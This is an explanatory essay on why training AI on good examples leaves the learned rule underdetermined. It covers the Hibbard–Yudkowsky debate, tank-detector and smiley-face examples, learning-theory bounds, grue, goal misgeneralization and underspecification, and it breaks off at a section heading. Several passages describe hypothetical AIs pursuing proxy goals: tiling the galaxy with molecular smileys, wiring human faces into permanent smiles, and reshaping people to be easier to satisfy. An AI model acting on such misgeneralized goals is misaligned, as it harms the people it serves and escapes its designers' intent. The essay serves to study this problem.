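# Why training an AI on good examples does not settle what it learns, whether or not it maximizes anything

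## What does the proposal say, and what was the first objection to it?

A common proposal for making an artificial intelligence (AI) safe is to train it on examples of good behaviour. Designers collect examples of what they want, train the system until its behaviour fits them, and then rely on it to behave the same way in new situations. The standard objection is that any finite set of examples fits many different rules. A system can match every example and still have learned a rule that its designers would reject, and they may not find out until a new situation reveals the difference. People disagree about how widely the objection applies. Its best-known early version described an AI that pursues one goal with all its power, and many people doubt that real systems are like that.

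Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that most human values are implicit. People rely on them without noticing, so nobody can write them down fully enough for a programmer to use. King Midas, for example, asked for gold without specifying that he still wanted to be able to eat. Examples seem to avoid this problem, because a person can often recognize good behaviour without being able to define it.

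### Three forms and a few terms

The proposal usually takes one of three forms. In imitation, people demonstrate the behaviour they want and the system learns to copy it. In classification, people label cases as good or bad and the system learns to label new ones. The designers can then use those labels to block bad actions or to steer another system. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, and its trainers (or a program acting for them) give it a higher numerical reward when it behaves well. Developers of language models combine all three.

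Suppose a grower wants a robot to pick ripe tomatoes in a greenhouse, and trains it in June on a few thousand pictures in which a worker has marked the ripe fruit. The *learner* is the procedure that takes this training data and returns a rule for handling new inputs. If the rule chooses actions (reach, cut, move on) based on what the robot observes, it is a *policy*. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training examples come from, and how often each occurs. Here it covers the plants in this greenhouse in June.

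Tomato plants ripen from the bottom up, so in June nearly all the ripe fruit hangs low. "Low on the plant" is a *proxy*, meaning a feature or goal that goes along with the intended one in training but may not elsewhere. In June, a robot that had learned to pick low fruit would do about as well as one that had learned to pick ripe fruit. By August the ripe fruit hangs higher, and the low-fruit robot starts to fail. This kind of difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use is called a *distribution shift*.

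Nothing so far involves an agent with a goal. An *expected-utility maximizer* is a much more particular thing: an agent that always picks the action with the highest average value according to one fixed scale of outcomes. For an action *a*, the average is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is the value of that outcome on the scale. An even chance of something worth 10, and otherwise nothing, comes to 5, so a maximizer prefers it to a certain 4. The *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction to the theory of choice, gives this as a model of how an ideally rational agent would choose, and adds that people depart from it in predictable ways (they let effort they can never get back sway them, for instance). The tomato robot need not calculate anything of the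 kind. It could run on a plain rule about which fruit to cut, and the rule could still be the wrong one.

### Hibbard's loving machines

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave an early and unusually explicit version of the proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in the journal *Computer Graphics*. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and machines far beyond human intelligence soon after. He did not trust fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and applying them takes judgement. He also disliked the thought of a superintelligent machine searching, like a lawyer, for loopholes in the laws that governed it. Instead of laws, he wanted to give the machines "unconditional love for all humans".

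His engineers would begin with fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces a machine's behavior and human unhappiness discourages it. This combines two of the usual forms, since a classifier trained on examples supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and would value the happiness they predicted.

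Hibbard did see some of the dangers. He warned against boiling the machines' values down to a single number such as average happiness, because that might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother, who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. (The lines for which people remember the column stop shortly before this warning.)

### The tank detector

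The objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. He made it in a chapter on AI risk drafted for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2007), and again in an essay of August 2008. Both times he relied on a story about tanks.

As Yudkowsky tells it in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each kind and kept the rest for testing. The network labelled all the test photographs correctly, but when the Pentagon ran its own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny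 days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

Holding back some photographs for testing is the standard check in machine learning, and it catches a network that has only memorized its examples. But these held-back photographs came from the same distribution as the training photographs, with the same pattern of clouds, so the proxy worked on them too and the check could not expose it.

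The story is probably not true. Yudkowsky said at the time that he had never found an original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, collects dozens of versions that contradict one another on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet, or plywood, and the giveaway is the clouds, the time of day, or two rolls of film developed differently. The earliest printed version Branwen found is from 1992, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. Jeff Kaufman notes in *Detecting Tanks* that the Dreyfuses call the story a legend and don't try to source it.

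The story does seem to have a real origin. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin said it came from him, in an e-mail that a contributor posted in the LessWrong discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*. About half a century earlier, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin remarked that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He did not report that anyone ever confirmed this. Branwen thinks the talk may have concerned work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964, on finding tanks in aerial photographs. Their paper mentions no failure, and a related report describes processing that removes absolute brightness. The Army then classified the final reports, so nobody could answer the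 rumour. In Branwen's reconstruction, Fredkin had raised a fair question, and people came to repeat it as fact.

So the tank story is not evidence of how often trained systems go wrong, but it is still a good illustration. The same LessWrong discussion includes a similar anecdote about an owner who tried to teach a dog to roll over. The dog instead learned to point its head at the owner and shuffle to the right until it had flipped all the way round, because that behaviour had earned the rewards.

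The Dreyfus version also shows that the objection is older than the debate about dangerous AI. The two brothers were critics of AI who wanted to show the limits of neural networks, and their argument doesn't involve catastrophe. In the passage Branwen reproduces, they wrote that when a network makes an association nobody expected, one could as well say that it had been acting on a different definition all along. They concluded that a network would share the human sense of a sensible generalization only if it also shared the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and upbringing. That condition is very strong, but it locates the difficulty where Yudkowsky later would.

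### The smiley faces

In June 2006 Yudkowsky asked several mailing lists for comments on his draft chapter, which used Hibbard's column as an example of what he called technical failure. Technical failure is when an AI's code executes faithfully but does not do what its author thinks it does, according to the definition quoted in a later critique, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. In the passage on Hibbard, which Hibbard (2006) reproduces in *Reply to AIRisk*, Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling people would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face with real smiles. If an AI with such values had enough power, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

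In his first reply, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard made three complaints. First, he said he had never proposed using networks like the army's. Second, he argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a system that recognizes human expressions better than any human can, and that such a system "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. Third, he had already changed his design. In a 2004 paper, he had replaced fixed recognition with recognition that keeps learning, reinforced by the agreement of the people it recognizes.

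Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the fault lay with supervised learning in general, and that Hibbard had not shown an algorithm that avoided it. Even a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the weather from the same tank photographs. That result looks stupid only to someone who has the programmers' purpose in mind. He also argued that trainers never get the chance to mark tiling things with molecular smileys as wrong, because a young AI cannot do it. Once the AI can, the trainers' frowns count for very little against the number of smileys.

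On 7 June, Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence, or that it can succeed at intelligence but must then fail at friendliness. Hibbard argued that the tank network was unintelligent, and that the smiley case assumed a machine that was intelligent enough to control a galaxy but had a component that could not recognize a face. If Yudkowsky needed an example, Hibbard wrote, he should attack a strong design, and Hibbard described one. It would recognize people and their emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning as people changed. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it could never gain by killing unhappy people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness.

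Five days later, Yudkowsky (2006) gave his best answer, which separated two abilities that Hibbard had been treating as one. Telling two things apart is trivial. A program can distinguish a photograph with a tank from one without by comparing their ones and zeros. Sorting things into the groups that somebody wants is a different problem, because nothing in a photograph specifies which group it belongs in. He illustrated this by reversing the tank story. In his version, researchers who wanted a weather detector used the same photographs and labels with a slightly different algorithm, and found to their dismay that it had learned to detect tanks. A superintelligence could certainly tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, but the question was whether it would classify them differently.

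He thought Hibbard's newer design had the same hole, since tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might pass for human agreement.

In his last message, Hibbard (2006) fell back on human consensus. He argued that people constantly depend on one another to classify things the same way, and manage to do it, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to do so too "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". People disagree about borderline cases, but hardly at all about whether a molecular smiley face is a human being.

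That reply runs into the same difficulty, because the trainers can reward agreement only in the cases they look at, and more than one rule will agree with them there. But Hibbard was also betting that a mind able to understand people well enough to be dangerous will have picked up their categories. Arguments about what the examples leave open cannot settle whether he was right, because that depends on which of the possible rules actual learners adopt. In 2006 neither man had a system on which to test this.

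### "Magical Categories"

The 2008 essay presents the argument most neatly, using two small datasets that Yudkowsky reworked from the correspondence. The AI is trained on eleven labelled items: three smiles, marked positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car, all marked negative. After becoming a superintelligence, it encounters eleven new items without labels. These include two galaxies, two nanofactories (imagined machines that build things molecule by molecule) and two molecular smiley faces, none of which resembles anything in its training data.

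| Item | Number in training | Number met later | Training label | Sorting the designers want | Rival sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smile | 3 | 1 | + | + | + |
| Frown | 4 | 2 | − | − | − |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | − | − | − |
| Boat or car | 2 | 0 | − | − | − |
| Galaxy | 0 | 2 | none | − | − |
| Nanofactory | 0 | 2 | none | − | − |
| Molecular smiley face | 0 | 2 | none | − | + |

Both sortings get all eleven training items right. They differ only in the last row, where the training data are blank. (With real images, the number of sortings that fit is astronomically large.) The data don't determine which sorting the AI will adopt or which one is correct. The AI's choice depends on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner pick one rule rather than another when both fit the data. The correct sorting depends on what the designers want, and nothing in the examples ensures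 that the AI will adopt it.

Yudkowsky explains why people find this hard to see. When they label examples, they draw on everything they care about, but the labels reflect only the considerations that affected those particular labels. He asks the reader to imagine an AI that learns from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece and must then judge whether switching off a patient's life support is murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that bear on the case never affected a label, and no amount of induction on the pictures will recover them. People faced with such a case can debate it and extend their concept. Hibbard felt that the meaning of "smile" excluded molecular smileys, but on Yudkowsky's account he was applying his own wishes to a case he had not met before. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the fallacy of magical categories, in which someone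 expects a simple word to produce all the desired behaviour.

The datasets prove that a rival sorting exists, but they give no reason to expect a learner to adopt it. The surrounding prose suggests more than this, and later critics of the essay object to exactly that gap. Yudkowsky is careful here to say only that the learner's bias "may not match" what the user has in mind. He had been much less careful in his e-mail to Hibbard of 6 June 2006, where he said outright that the proposal would destroy the world if somebody carried it out.

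### Where the maximizer comes in

The argument so far doesn't involve an agent that maximizes anything; a tank detector doesn't make plans. A maximizer first appears late in the essay, in a sarcastic aside where Yudkowsky imitates a hopeful novice who has just trained a classifier on good and bad things: "Hook that up to an expected utility maximizer and you're done!"

The argument has two steps. In the learning step, a learner fits its examples but learns the wrong concept. In the maximizing step, someone gives that concept to an expected-utility maximizer as its scale of value. The galaxy of smileys requires both steps. A classifier that counts a molecular smiley as a smile mislabels a photograph, which does no further harm unless someone acts on the label. A powerful maximizer with the same concept will find that it can make vastly more smileys than smiling people out of the same atoms,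 and will start making smileys.

The maximizing step can also go wrong by itself. Yudkowsky imagines that Hibbard gives the AI a concept of "smile" that covers every human expression Hibbard would accept and nothing else. This AI behaves well while it is weak, because it can only produce smiles by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it wires human faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies. Hibbard later accepted something close to this, conceding in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that his machine would maximize its reinforcement by modifying people until they were easier to satisfy. He wrote that this error made the smiley argument moot, but he still maintained that the argument was wrong. He gave up the maximizing step and kept his view of the learning step. According to his own chronology, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, by the end of that year his paper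 on avoiding unintended AI behaviour had won a prize from Yudkowsky's institute, and he had joined the institute as a research associate.

Many critics of the older arguments for AI risk object to the idea of a maximizer. Heylighen, a recent example, argues that language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own. He also argues that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function, because the variables that matter in the real world interact and the number of possible outcomes explodes. If he is right, nobody can build the machine in the paperclip and smiley scenarios. A rough approximation to a maximizer might still do plenty of harm. But even if the critics are right about maximizing, the problem of learning remains, since a learner with no utility function can still learn to detect the weather when it was meant to detect tanks. Heylighen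 comes close to this problem when he concludes that the real challenge is to make sure language models intelligently apply the ethical values they have learned. He is hopeful because he thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. Like Hibbard's proposal, this depends on what the learner picks up from its training.

Yudkowsky's side has since restated the argument without the maximizer. The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, discuss why an AI might end up pursuing something its training did not aim at. They use the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might have some preference for moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, for approving looks from its owner, or for bright colours. Most likely, according to the resources, it has a jumble of such preferences that happen to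 produce a red barn under training conditions. If the conditions change, or the AI becomes much smarter, the same drives may settle into a different balance. On this account, today's friendly chatbots are in the same position.

The barn painter has more goals than the smiley AI, and its behavior is also harder to predict. The smiley AI had one definite wrong concept, so one could at least say what it would do. The answer in the book's resources to what the barn painter would pursue if it got a lot smarter is "Who knows!" The supporting argument is an analogy with evolution, which "trained" people to reproduce but produced creatures most of whom don't try to donate to sperm banks. The resources also include an online poll, with a caution not to take it too seriously, in which about half of some 1,500 respondents declined to pay a dollar for the genetic equivalent of more than 21,000 children.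 Such an analogy can make it plausible that training on an outcome produces drives that are only correlated with that outcome, but it cannot show how often AI training does this or how far the drives would diverge.

### Three claims

Writers on both sides often slide between three claims of very different strength.

Claim A is that however well a system does on its training examples, and on held-back examples of the same kind, it is not guaranteed to do what its designers want under a distribution shift. A single rival rule that fits the data is enough to establish this, and the two datasets supply one. Hibbard never really contested the claim. In his last message he wrote that he did not think a proof of perpetual friendliness was possible, and that "more likely" was about the best that could be achieved.

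Claim B is that a learner is likely to learn a wrong rule. How likely depends on the learner, the examples and the size of the shift, so only evidence about real learners can confirm the claim. Hibbard denied Claim B when he appealed to human consensus, and the barn-painter answer assumes it.

Claim C is that a wrong rule would be catastrophic. Whether it would be depends on what the rule is, how powerful the system acting on it is, and whether people could notice and correct the error in time. In the example of the smiley-filled galaxy, the catastrophe happens because the system is a maximizer. Anyone who keeps claim C without assuming a maximizer has to explain how else a wrong rule would lead to catastrophe.

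## Why can finite examples not settle which rule is learned?

Claim A requires only one rival rule that fits the examples. If the case is small enough, one can count all of them.

Suppose the tomato robot gets three yes/no facts about each fruit: whether it is ripe (*a*), whether it hangs low (*b*) and whether the sun is on it (*c*). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. A rule assigns "pick" or "leave" to each of the eight, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The grower wants the rule "follow *a*", which is to pick ripe fruit and leave the rest.

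Suppose also that in June ripeness and height agree without exception. The training pictures then cover only four of the eight situations.

| Ripe (*a*) | Low (*b*) | Sun (*c*) | Label in June | Follow *a* | Follow *b* | Both *a* and *b* | Either *a* or *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | leave | leave | leave | leave | leave |
| no | no | yes | leave | leave | leave | leave | leave |
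| yes | yes | no | pick | pick | pick | pick | pick |
| yes | yes | yes | pick | pick | pick | pick | pick |
| yes | no | no | none | pick | leave | leave | pick |
| yes | no | yes | none | pick | leave | leave | pick |
| no | yes | no | none | leave | pick | leave | pick |
| no | yes | yes | none | leave | pick | leave | pick |

The labels fix what the robot does in the top four rows. In each of the bottom four, it could either pick or not pick, so 2^4 = 16 rules fit everything it has seen. The table shows four of them. Others are stranger, such as a rule that picks only what is in the sun when ripeness and height disagree.

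A million more June pictures would not rule out any of the sixteen rules, because each picture would repeat one of the top four rows. Testing on held-back June pictures doesn't help either, since all sixteen rules give the right answer for every one.

One picture of a different kind rules out many more rules. If a worker marks a single ripe fruit that hangs high and in the shade, eight rules remain, and "follow *b*" is eliminated. "Either *a* or *b*" survives until somebody marks an unripe fruit that hangs low. To get down to one rule, the workers would have to label all eight situations. That is easy with three yes/no features, but with twenty there are 1,048,576 situations, and the number of possible rules has more than 315,000 digits. In any realistic task most situations stay unlabelled, and something other than the examples determines how the learner fills them in.

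### What learning theory does guarantee

Machine learning does come with guarantees, but they address a problem related to this example, which is that a learner may simply memorize its data. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from colour and softness which papayas are tasty. One possible rule repeats the known verdict for every papaya already tasted and answers "not tasty" for all the others. It makes no mistakes on the sample, but if half of the island's papayas are tasty, it is wrong about half of the new ones, a failure called *overfitting*.

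The simplest guarantee against overfitting concerns a finite set *H* of candidate rules, which the learner has before it sees any data. Assume that at least one rule in *H* is always right, and that the *m* training examples are independent draws from the training distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, any rule from *H* that the learner finds to fit all *m* examples satisfies

error ≤ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

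Here |*H*| is the number of rules in the set, and δ is the chance of an unrepresentative sample. A rule's error is the probability that it is wrong about a new situation drawn from the same distribution as the examples. *COS 511*, the notes of a Princeton course (Schapire and Xi, 2008), gives the bound in this form.

For the tomato robot, |*H*| is 256. With δ = 0.05 and 100 labelled fruit, the bound is (5.55 + 3.00)/100, or about 8.5%. So unless the sample was unlucky, a rule that fits all hundred examples will misclassify at most about 8.5% of new June tomatoes.

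The proof of the bound counts a rule as bad if its error is greater than some number ε. A bad rule gets a single random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and *m* independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |*H*| e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. For example, a rule that errs on a tenth of June tomatoes would fit 100 random examples about once in 38,000 tries. Even if all 256 rules were that bad, the chance that any of them fit all 100 examples would be under 1%.

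This covers many learners. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that *H* could contain every predictor that a C++ program of up to a billion bits can implement. The bound is then very loose, but it still holds.

In this proof, a mistake on a training example eliminates a bad rule, and "follow *b*" never makes such a mistake. The situations in which ripeness and height disagree have probability zero in June, so whatever the rule does in them, its error under the June distribution is exactly 0%. If the grower collected 10,000 examples instead of 100, the bound would fall from 8.5% to 0.085%, and "follow *b*" would still satisfy it. Yet this rule gives the wrong answer in four of the eight possible situations. If ripeness and height disagree for half of the fruit in August, the robot will be wrong about that half.

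Real proxies are seldom perfect. Suppose 1% of June tomatoes break the link. A random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing no such tomato, and then it can't rule out "follow *b*". A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain one, so more June data helps here, unless the learner treats a 1% error as noise. If the learner does end up with "follow *b*", its error is 1% in June but rises to 50% if such tomatoes are fifty times as common in August. In general, if no situation becomes more than *k* times as frequent as it was in training, no rule's error grows more than *k*-fold. For a situation that had probability zero in training, there is no such *k*, and a rule's training error puts no limit on its error there.

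Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* that when several models do equally well on familiar data, a developer needs further assumptions to choose which one to use on unfamiliar data. They doubt that more data and larger models alone will remove this need. They think data from several different environments can help, as the high tomato did.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

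People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems against the hope that a better learner could settle which rule is learned from finite examples. These theorems compare all possible learners with one another.

For a small example, suppose a learner fills in the bottom four rows of the table above in any way. There are still sixteen possible sets of correct answers for those rows. The learner's guess matches one set in all four rows. It is wrong in one row for four of the sets, in two rows for six, in three rows for four, and in all four rows for the last one. Averaged over the sixteen sets, every learner gets half of the rows wrong, including one that guesses by tossing a coin.

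In general, every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2 if there are finitely many situations and two possible labels, errors count only on situations that were not in the training data, and every possible true rule has equal weight in the average. David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, illustrates them with cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing among learners by how well they do on held-back data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the learner that does worst on that data. Averaged over all possible true rules, the two methods do equally well.

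This result depends on giving all sixteen truths equal weight, so it does not show that learning is hopeless or that all learners are equally good in practice. If all sixteen are equally likely, each missing row stays at fifty-fifty whatever the examples were, so the examples carry no information about it and no learner can be expected to predict it better than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, discuss an old criticism that this assumption already excludes learning. They quote an earlier paper's description of such a world as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

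Wolpert uses equal weights as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the world. He insists only that it isn't enough to say that the real world has regularities. A learner does well when its leanings match the regularities of the problems it meets, and anyone who recommends a learner should be able to say why they match. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has misplaced the burden of proof, because he never gave a good reason for equal weights, or for assigning any probabilities to possible truths at all.

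Claim A doesn't depend on who is right, because a weaker version of the theorem needs no weights. Any learner that works from data alone does badly on some task that another learner does well on. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that if there are fewer training examples than half the number of possible situations, then for some distribution and true rule the learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. A learner that started out favouring the true rule would make no errors on the same task.

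In that theorem, the learner fails even without a distribution shift, because it has seen too few examples and can still choose any rule that fits them. The usual remedy is to restrict the candidate rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods are best understood as procedures that take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules. Their guarantees then hold relative to the set that someone chose.

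Suppose the greenhouse designers exclude every rule that looks at height. The June examples cover all four combinations of ripeness and sunshine, so exactly one of the remaining rules fits the labels, and it is "follow *a*". If the designers instead exclude every rule that looks at ripeness, the same labels single out "follow *b*". The designers can make the right exclusion because they already know which feature matters, which the examples don't show.

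### Green and grue

Philosophers know the problem from Nelson Goodman, who posed it in 1954 as a "new riddle of induction". *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a lecture note from the University of Notre Dame, begins with an argument that looks perfectly good. Someone examines a thousand emeralds, finds that each one is green, and concludes that all emeralds are green. Now define a new word. An object is *grue* if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. All thousand emeralds are grue as well. The same form of argument then leads to the conclusion that all emeralds are grue, and so that the next one to come out of the ground will be blue. (No emerald changes colour here. The word merely groups old green things with new blue ones.)

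"Green" and "grue", like *a* and *b* in the June pictures, agree on every case in the data and disagree on the rest, and another thousand emeralds would support both equally. Grue is harder in one way, because the grower can look for a ripe tomato high on the plant, but nobody can examine an emerald that nobody has examined. Some situations that worry people about AI, such as Yudkowsky's galaxy of smileys, are more like the emerald because the trainers cannot label them in advance.

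Goodman argued that "grue" needs a definition that mentions when somebody looked only if one starts with "green" and "blue". This was his answer to most people's first reaction, that such a definition is a cheat. Let *bleen* things be blue if somebody has observed them before now, and green otherwise. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before now and bleen if not, which also mentions observation. One can object that nobody talks like this, and that "green" is tied to everything else people know about minerals and light in a way that "grue" is not. That seems a good reason to bet on green, but it comes from outside the list of emeralds, so a learner that has only the list cannot use it.

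Thirty years after he posed the riddle, Goodman (1984) wrote that a valid induction needs both certain formal relations among the sentences and "right categorization". He added that a category is not a sentence and so cannot be true or false. If he is right, checking more facts will not by itself show that a learner is using the right categories. Hibbard had hoped that machines would pick up the human categories, and perhaps they do, but then something besides the labels must be responsible.

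### Alice's flights

The same problem arises when a system has to learn what a person wants. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system trained with correct feedback keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, mostly describe this failure in neural networks, but they also work through an example simple enough to check by hand.

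Alice wants an assistant to book her flights, and lets it learn from her past bookings. The assistant describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops, and whether any of it is at night (1 if so, 0 if not). It gives each of these a weight θ and adds up a score:

score = θ_cost · cost + θ_stops · stops + θ_night · night.

It looks for weights under which Alice's past choices score highest, then books the new flight with the highest score. Alice's real weights, in the same order, are [−1, −5, −3]. She dislikes paying and flying at night, but dislikes stops most.

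The training data are two menus of three flights each. The last three rows of the table are an extra menu, made up to show what happens next.

| Menu | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with [−1, −5, −3] | Score with [1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1, Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Training 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| Training 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2, Alice's choice | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
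| Training 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Training 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |
| New | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| New | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| New | 9 | 0 | 1 | −12 | 11 |

Each choice tells the assistant that the chosen flight scores at least as high as each flight Alice passed over. Comparing the first two rows gives 7θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 4θ_cost + θ_stops + θ_night, which simplifies to θ_stops ≤ 3θ_cost. The two menus allow four such comparisons. Two of them come to the same thing, so three constraints are left:

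- θ_stops ≤ 3θ_cost
- θ_stops ≤ θ_night − θ_cost
- θ_stops ≤ θ_night + θ_cost

The right-hand sides are −3, −2 and −4 for Alice's real weights, and 3, 1 and 3 for the weights [1, −5, 2]. In both cases, −5 is below all three. An assistant that learned the second set would therefore reproduce every booking Alice ever made, even though its weights would be those of someone who enjoys paying more and flying at night.

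On both menus Alice took the only non-stop flight, so the data show that she hates stops but very little else about her preferences. If the weight on stops is −5, any weight on cost between −1 and 1 and any weight on night flights of −4 or more will fit the data. Because the weight on cost can be positive or negative, the data do not settle whether Alice likes or dislikes a higher price.

Every flight on the new menu is non-stop, so the weight on stops no longer affects the ranking. Alice would take the daytime flight that costs 3. The assistant ranks the three flights in the reverse of her order, so it books her last choice, the night flight that costs 9. In the test case that Shah and colleagues use, the learned weights also lead to the worst available flight. If Alice had chosen just once between a cheap and an expensive flight that were otherwise alike, her choice would have ruled out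 these weights, just as one high tomato ruled out "follow *b*".

This assistant picks the option with the highest score, so it is a maximizer in a modest sense, but the ambiguity is already in the weights before they are used to choose. The same weights could be used only to mark each flight as acceptable or not, with a pass mark of −11.5 for Alice's real weights and 5 for the learned weights. Both filters accept the two flights Alice booked and reject the four she didn't, so they classify the training data identically. On the new menu, Alice's filter accepts the two daytime flights and rejects the night flight, while the other filter rejects the cheapest flight and accepts the night flight. They disagree about two of the three flights, even though neither filter compares options or tries to get the best of anything. The same ambiguity arises among the sixteen tomato rules, which don't have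 scores at all.

Shah and colleagues argue that any learner can go wrong when two settings of its parameters both do well on the training data but behave differently on later data. Which setting training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias and on chance, such as the random initial values of a neural network's parameters.

### Reading a goal off behaviour

The flight assistant is a simple case of *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a learner watches an agent act and tries to infer the reward it is pursuing. This would be a natural way to turn demonstrations of good behaviour into a goal for a machine. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes several reasons why behaviour in one environment cannot reveal the reward behind it.

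Some of the ambiguity is harmless. An agent that values four places at 1, 2, 3 and 4 will behave exactly like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every possible environment, because the two scales differ only in their units and zero point. Observing an agent also can't rule out the trivial answer that it gets the same reward everywhere, because any action would then be optimal.

The ambiguity matters when two rewards explain the same behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a small maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, though less, and go through *y* whenever one of the shortest paths to *x* does. Both explanations predict the same steps from every starting point in this maze, so watching the agent for longer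 would not show which is correct.

Moving the walls helps reveal what the agent values. In one rearranged maze, its behaviour shows that *y* is worth something to it. In another, it heads for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, which gives an idea of how much each square is worth to it.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can recover an agent's reward to any desired precision, apart from harmless differences in units, unless the agent doesn't care about anything. The experimenter first finds the best state by offering the agent choices between many pairs of states at a time, halving the list of candidates with each experiment, and then finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the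 odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so for a hundred states, finding the best one takes about seven experiments.

The results are much worse with a single environment. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The best single-maze method that Amin and Singh tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

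So someone who can choose the situations can remove the ambiguity. But the proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally for one fixed reward, and human demonstrators don't. It also assumes that the experimenter can connect states at will and has a complete list of them, which people training an AI to behave well in the world at large don't have. Amin and Singh call that degree of control unrealistic, and go on to study experimenters who can only choose from a limited set of environments.

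Designers who watch a finished system behave well in tests face the same problem as the learner watching the agent in the maze, because several goals may account for what they see. To tell these goals apart, they have to put the system in situations where the goals lead to different actions. To find such situations on purpose, they need some idea of what the goals might be.

This establishes only claim A. Sixteen rules fit the June labels, but that doesn't mean a real learner would arrive at "follow *a*" only one time in sixteen, because learners have inductive biases and don't pick rules at random. Whether counting rules is any guide to those biases is disputed. The example doesn't establish claim C either, since the worst outcome so far is that Alice paid too much for a night flight.

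## Does the problem appear in learners that pursue no goal at all?

Nobody can list every rule that fits a large neural network's training data, but one can train the network again and check whether the result is the same. A number called the random seed determines everything in training that would otherwise be left to chance, including the network's starting parameters. If two runs with the same data and code but different seeds produce rules that behave differently, the data and code did not determine which rule the network learned.

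D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this problem in systems that classify images, compare sentences and predict illness, none of which plans or pursues anything. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-back data from the training distribution. This is underdetermination in practice. They trained each system several times, changing only the seed or something equally arbitrary, and checked that the resulting predictors scored alike on held-back data. Then they compared the predictors on a "stress test", a set of inputs that differs from the training data in a chosen way.

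### Same training, different rules

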